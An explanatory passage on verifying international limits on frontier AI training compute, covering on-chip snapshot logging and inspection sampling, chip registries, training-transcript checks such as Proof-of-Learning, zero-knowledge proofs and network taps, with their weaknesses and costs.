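The developer can hand over the hash without revealing the model's weights. A server can also record when each hash arrives, which dates the snapshot without relying on the developer's clock.

Pausing one chip to take a snapshot can delay all the others in a synchronised run, so snapshots should be as rare as possible while still leaving at least one on most of the chips involved.

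### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can check a random sample of chips. The number they need is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Threshold, in FLOP | 5 × 10^26 |
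| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (H100) |
| T | Days the developer takes to perform H FLOP beyond the threshold | 30 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| e | A mathematical constant | About 2.718 |

Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days takes about 193,000 chips at full speed, or 19.3 percent of the million. Each chip makes three snapshots a month on average, so the chance that it makes none is e^(−3), or 5 percent, and the other 95 percent of the chips hold at least one. An inspector who picks a chip at random therefore has this chance of finding an incriminating snapshot:

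0.193 × 0.95 = 18.3 percent

The chance that none of s chips incriminates the developer is 0.817^s. This falls to 10 percent when s is 11.4, so the inspector has to check 12 chips a month.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, or 10^27 FLOP in this example. If negotiators wanted to catch every run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they could set the legal limit at half that figure, and inspectors would then need 24 chips a month. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they would need 627 a month.

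A developer gains little by training more slowly. If it spread the same work over 90 days, it would need only 64,000 chips, but inspectors would have three monthly chances to find one of them, so they would need to check only 13 chips a month instead of 12. Training faster makes detection more likely. If the developer used 579,000 chips for ten days, only 63 percent would hold a snapshot, but checking 12 chips would still expose the run 99.6 percent of the time.

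An inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. This can happen in the data centre or, if the developer doesn't want inspectors inside, at a neutral site. Shavit also estimates how much inspection it would take to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

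### Chips outside the system

The formula holds only if the inspector knows about every chip. A developer with 50,000 secret H100s could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 116 days, and no sample of its declared chips would reveal this.

Shavit therefore wants an international directory that follows each chip from the factory to its final owner. He considers this feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary quality. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by then, many without the security features the system needs. Governments may never locate some of these chips, and the system could not reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on them.

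Random inspections would also help find chips that disappear after registration. Suppose a developer secretly moved 50,000 of its million registered chips to another site. An inspector who asked to see 12 random chips a month would have a 46 percent chance of requesting a missing one in the first month and a 91 percent chance within four months. If only 5,000 chips were missing, the monthly chance would be 6 percent, so a sample large enough to catch a huge training run can easily miss a small theft or diversion.

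Several companies might also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. Inspectors could respond by sampling all the companies' chips as if they belonged to one owner.

Some chips would need an exemption, because inspectors cannot yet reliably tell training from other scientific computing. Until they can, the system can show only that the chips a developer lets inspectors monitor were not used in a forbidden run.

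### Tampering with the log

A developer might replace the firmware with a version that takes no snapshots. To prevent this, chips would accept only firmware with the chipmaker's digital signature, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that include logging. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. The chips would also have to reject older versions without logging. They would have to report which version they were running well before an inspection, because otherwise a developer could install the correct firmware the day before.

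A state that has the chips in its own laboratories might still defeat these protections, though tamper-evident packaging could make the damage harder to hide. Collusion between the chipmaker and the state is a harder problem, since they could build a deliberate flaw into the chip from the start. Shavit recommends publishing the design of the security hardware so that other states can look for flaws, but accepts that his proposal doesn't fully solve this.

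### Checking a training transcript

A snapshot contains only one piece of a model, so the inspector cannot tell from it alone whether it came from a huge run or a small experiment. The developer must therefore supply a training transcript for each snapshot, containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The inspector can then see how much computing had gone into the model by the time the chip took the snapshot.

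The developer might invent a transcript, so the inspector has to test it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in 2021, called Proof-of-Learning, to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves:

1. The inspector checks that the starting weights look random.
2. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
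3. For each pair, the inspector starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one, using the data and settings in the transcript.
4. The inspector measures the difference between the result and the developer's later checkpoint.

A segment passes if:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here W is the developer's later checkpoint, W′ is the inspector's version, the bars denote the distance between them, and ε is the permitted error. ε cannot be zero because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Researchers have since found ways to exploit this tolerance to forge transcripts.

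A forger could also fake only a few segments and hope that the inspector checks others. If a tenth of the segments are fake, 22 random checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred is fake, the inspector needs about 230 checks for the same chance. In a run with 10,000 segments, 230 checks would mean repeating about 2.3 percent of the training.

Verifying compliance with a treaty is harder than proving ownership of a model. A thief gains nothing by forging a training transcript if that costs more than training a new model, but a government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of training. The government also has the real transcript and can base a false one on it.

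Shavit suggests several defences. The rules could require developers to generate the starting weights from a short published number, the seed, so that they could not present a half-trained model as a new one. Developers could also commit to their data and settings by recording a hash of them before training. Because they would not yet know which weights the chips would save, they could not design a false history to match. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. These defences do not prove that forgery is impossible, and Shavit leaves a reliable method to future research.

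Developers will also object to showing their data and weights to a foreign inspector. The proposed solution is a small group of computers that both sides trust and that are cut off from all networks. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real files into these computers. The computers check the files against the hashes, rerun the selected segments of training and report whether the transcript passed. Both sides would still have to agree on computers they could trust.

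### Tests of training transcripts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They call any method of proving which data produced a model a Proof-of-Training-Data. Like the method that Kuditipudi and colleagues later used to link models to runs, their test relies on the tendency of models to remember recent examples best. They measure this as:

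memorisation = average error on unseen texts − error on the training text

If a model's average error is 3.2 on unseen texts and 3.0 on a training text, its memorisation of that text is 0.2. The inspector calculates the memorisation of each segment of the transcript at several checkpoints. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the segment, then fade. If the developer never trained on the data, or invented the checkpoint, the jump should be missing.

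The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models with 70 million and one billion weights. It was clearer in the larger Pythia model. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through the same data twice in different orders.

The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the reported data the developer skipped. Suppose the inspector picks a threshold for the jump in memorisation that 10 percent of unseen texts fall below. If the developer had skipped every text in a segment, about 10 percent of the segment's texts would fall below it too. If only 2 percent do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them.

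Choi and colleagues combine this with a seed calculated from the dataset itself. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger who changes the data changes these too. They report that their methods defeated all published attacks on Proof-of-Learning and added as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for the original run. But the methods will probably miss a change to only a few examples, and they work only if the inspector can see the data and weights.

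The test also assumes that models briefly memorise their data, which may not always happen, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. It works only for training on fixed examples with known answers, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data from those attempts doesn't exist before the run, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance.

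Their own method makes different chips produce exactly the same weights, which removes the tolerance that forgers exploit. This is difficult even with identical software and seeds. When they trained the same image model on three types of Nvidia chip, its accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent.

In this method, the developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each step, which usually removes the differences between chips. Rounding alone fails when a result lies close to a rounding boundary. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, one might calculate 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way its chip rounded in such cases, and the inspector's chip rounds the same way.

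Once the same computation always gives exactly the same result, the two sides can compare hashes instead of large files. They arrange the hashes in a tree, where each one covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree to the first disputed checkpoint. For 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten steps.

Srivastava and colleagues exactly replicated the training of an image model with 23 million weights and of GPT-2, which they list at 117 million. Both models were far smaller than those a treaty would cover. Comparing weights at every step, as in Proof-of-Learning, would have needed more than 140 times as much storage as their scheme. The scheme was designed for customers who pay a company to train a model, and the auditor repeats the whole run, whereas an inspector of a 10^27 FLOP run could realistically repeat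 only selected segments.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a statement about its training is true without revealing the data or weights behind it. In principle, neither an inspector nor a shared computer would need to see the developer's secrets. The obstacle is cost, since Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for training, which would raise the price of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

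In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could reduce the overhead for the developer to a few percent. Most earlier systems prove a simplified version of the calculation that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. The new design would check samples of the rounded arithmetic that the chips really perform:

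1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every update. Independent devices hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The inspector picks updates at random. The developer repeats them on its own chips and produces a proof that the results match the published hashes and follow the declared procedure.

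Each proof checks only a sample of the numbers. If 1 percent of the entries in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is:

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20

The proofs could also enforce a compute cap directly by keeping a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP used in update t

The developer would have to prove at each sampled update that F(t) was still below the cap. The inspector would learn that this run had obeyed the rule but not how the model worked. The developer could still do a second run on undeclared chips without proving anything, so the inspector would still need the directory of chips.

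Nobody has built the full system. The only part measured so far is the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2 to 10 percent, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run to train a model with 405 billion weights. They also say that nobody has shown a zero-knowledge proof, using the chips' own arithmetic, of the step that calculates weight corrections in a language model. They call this the highest-risk part of their plan, and their first target is a model with only a million weights.

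The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or runs spread across several data centres. A developer could therefore do much of today's most advanced training outside its scope without cheating.

### Recording traffic through network taps

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it:

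1. A piece of fused glass fibre splits the light in the cable and sends part of it to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the data in batches and sends out only the hashes.
3. The inspector and the developer both receive the hashes and note the time. The developer calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
4. The developer keeps the original data, or enough information to recreate it.
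5. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The developer loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own building, which repeat the work and check whether it followed the rules.

The last step uses at least three computers: one that the developer trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. They must agree before any result leaves the building.

By default, Cankaya's taps monitor the connection between a group of servers and the outside world. A group that serves users might contain a few hundred chips. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or also tap the much faster cables inside it. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes taps between machines. If the software is fixed, an honest repeat of an update should reproduce the same traffic, so the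 hashes can expose a false transcript. Neither these taps nor Cankaya's default ones would capture data that passes between chips in the same machine.

Rival states cannot trust each other's electronics, which is the reason for moving the monitoring off the chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. With taps, the two sides need to jointly inspect only simple parts such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, and each side otherwise relies on its own computers.

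A developer might try to send data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. The design uses filters and deliberate interference to keep such leaks below one kilobit per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 140 GB model would take about 35 years. Someone could still carry the model out on a drive, so the system also depends on guards who monitor everyone entering and leaving.

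False alarms are another problem, because chips sometimes make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours, and a single one can look the same as deliberate tampering. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but dismissing them all would give a cheater a ready excuse. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

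### Taps and on-chip logging compared

| | On-chip logging | Network taps |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chip's firmware, security hardware and manufacturer | Simple parts that both can inspect, and the guards |
| Main weakness | The developer has physical possession of the chips | Data may bypass the taps or stay inside the monitored group |
| Use in existing data centres | Only on chips with suitable security features | Intended for any existing chips, with new equipment and guards |
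| Tests so far | None of the full system | None of the full system |
| Estimated time | Six to ten years for chips designed for verification | Weeks or months to install, once a working design exists |

The time estimates are not directly comparable. The six to ten years cover designing, certifying and installing new chips, and come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative. They expect a deployable proof of concept of their own system within about 36 months, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. Shavit hoped to use security features that some chips may already have, which would be quicker than making new chips but might not satisfy a rival state. Cankaya's weeks or months are a goal for installation, not a forecast of when the technology will be ready.

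One advantage of taps is that similar equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But a treaty would need taps that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second and withstand attack by a government. It is also unclear whether splitting the light would disturb the fastest cables between AI chips.

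The two approaches could work together, since a developer would then have to falsify both the chips' logs and the record of their traffic. Snapshots also show what was in a chip's memory even if the data never crossed a tapped cable, and taps do not depend on the chip's firmware.

### How long the record lasts

Unlike xenon, snapshots and traffic hashes exist only if someone installed the equipment before the run, so they cannot provide evidence about models developers have already trained. They also depend on continued consent, because a state that leaves the agreement can switch off the logging and remove the taps, though the other parties would see it do so. Under Shavit's scheme, refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt.

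The record can last as long as the rules require, because a hash doesn't decay as xenon does. The inspector can keep a separate copy of the hashes, which the developer cannot delete. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so a million chips, each making a snapshot every ten days on average, would produce only about 1.2 GB of hashes a year.

The hashes are useless without the files they refer to, and these are much larger:

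- A snapshot of a billion weights takes up about 2 GB. Each chip would make about 37 a year, or 73 GB, which is easy to store.

- A transcript needs full checkpoints. Keeping all the hourly ones from the earlier example of a 90-day run would require 21,600 TB.

- A cable carrying 400 gigabits per second transmits about 4,300 TB a day. Nobody is likely to store all the traffic from thousands of such cables for years, so the developer would have to keep enough information to recreate it.

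A developer can recreate old traffic or weights only if its training is exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing the weights from only the latest 100 updates, which takes 81 TB for a model with 405 billion weights. To check an older update, the developer would have to reproduce every step from a saved checkpoint to that update, and might have to keep suitable chips and software for years to do so.

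Storage costs may therefore determine how long the evidence lasts. A 2021 US rule required federal agencies with the most advanced level of security logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The government withdrew that rule in May 2026. A treaty meant to expose a training run a year later would need a far longer retention period.

A long retention period would also let inspectors re-examine old evidence with better methods. Cankaya notes that a cheater would then have to defeat future tests as well as current ones. For example, if researchers found a new way to detect forged transcripts, an inspector could apply it to a run that had passed inspection years earlier, provided the developer still had the files.
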